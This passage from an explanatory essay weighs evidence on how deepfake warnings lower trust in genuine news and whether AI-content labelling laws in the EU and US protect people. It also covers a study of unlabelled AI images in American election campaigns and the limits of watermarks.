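The evidence is firmer that alarm makes people doubt genuine material. Altay and Acerbi cite two experiments. In one, warnings about deepfakes made people more sceptical of real videos as well as fake ones. In the other, hearing politicians and other prominent people talk about fake news lowered people's belief in true news. Players of Müller and Choong's voice game also recognised fewer genuine recordings in 2026 than in 2021.

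The harm a general warning does depends on how much of what people see is false. Suppose a person sees 100 news items, five of them false, and the warning makes the person 10 percentage points less likely to believe each one. On average, it prevents 0.5 false beliefs (5 × 0.1) and 9.5 true ones (95 × 0.1), so it does 19 times as much harm as good if believing a false item is as bad as rejecting a true one. If believing a false item is 20 times as bad, as it might be when the item is a request for a bank transfer, the warning does slightly more good than harm.

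Altay and Acerbi compare people's interest in warnings to a smoke detector, which should go off too often rather than too seldom because a missed fire does more harm than a false alarm. The comparison suits fraud, where checking a suspicious call takes a minute, better than news, where each false alarm also reduces trust in accurate reporting. Simon and Altay add that preoccupation with AI can distract governments from other threats to elections, such as intimidation of election officials and rules that stop people from voting.

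### Whether disclosure rules ask too much of people

Many governments have responded by requiring labels. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Companies that build AI generators must also mark their output in a machine-readable form.

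In the US, 26 states passed laws on AI in elections between 2019 and 2025, and 24 of them required labels. Nearly all of these laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the 30 to 120 days before a vote. In October 2026, Representative Shontel Brown proposed a federal rule requiring altered video or audio of candidates to carry a disclaimer or a symbol like the copyright sign.

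To examine whether campaigns label AI-generated material, Gueorguieva and colleagues used AI detectors on websites, emails and posts on X from 12,977 American candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. Neither the candidate nor the platform had labelled any of 505 posts whose images the detector had flagged as AI-generated.

Many of those images may not have needed a label. The detector mistook about one real image in ten for AI in a check on 340 images. It flagged only 6.1% of images in the campaign material, so a large share of the 505 images, possibly most, could have been ordinary photographs. The laws also would not cover harmless AI images or images posted long before the vote. The study is good evidence that labels are rare, but it does not show that campaigns often broke the law.

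Candidates in states with such laws did not use measurably less AI overall. Candidates for federal office used slightly less once a law was in force, though Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that the law may not be the cause. They could not separate deceptive AI content from other AI content, so the laws may have deterred some deceptive advertisements without changing total AI use.

A label protects people only if they notice it, believe it and then judge the content differently. In the experiments on AI-written arguments, labels did not change how people judged the content. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which warning labels raised people's success at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still missed them. They also report that people who know a lot about AI are deceived just as often as others, so public education may not be an effective substitute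 for labels.

Labels may still be worth having for other reasons. Some people want to know whether they are talking to a machine, regardless of how it affects their opinions, and labels would let researchers count AI content without relying on error-prone detectors. But criminals who use cloned voices won't disclose it, so disclosure rules offer almost no protection against impersonation fraud.

Other rules do not depend on the recipient's ability to spot a fake. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that existing legal restrictions on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. The ruling applies whether or not the person who answers can tell that the voice is synthetic. Machine-readable marks do not depend on that ability either, because platforms can check for them automatically. Bengio and colleagues warn that skilled users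 can remove these marks, especially when they run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. They recommend combining the marks with other safeguards, such as secure records of origin in genuine photographs and recordings.
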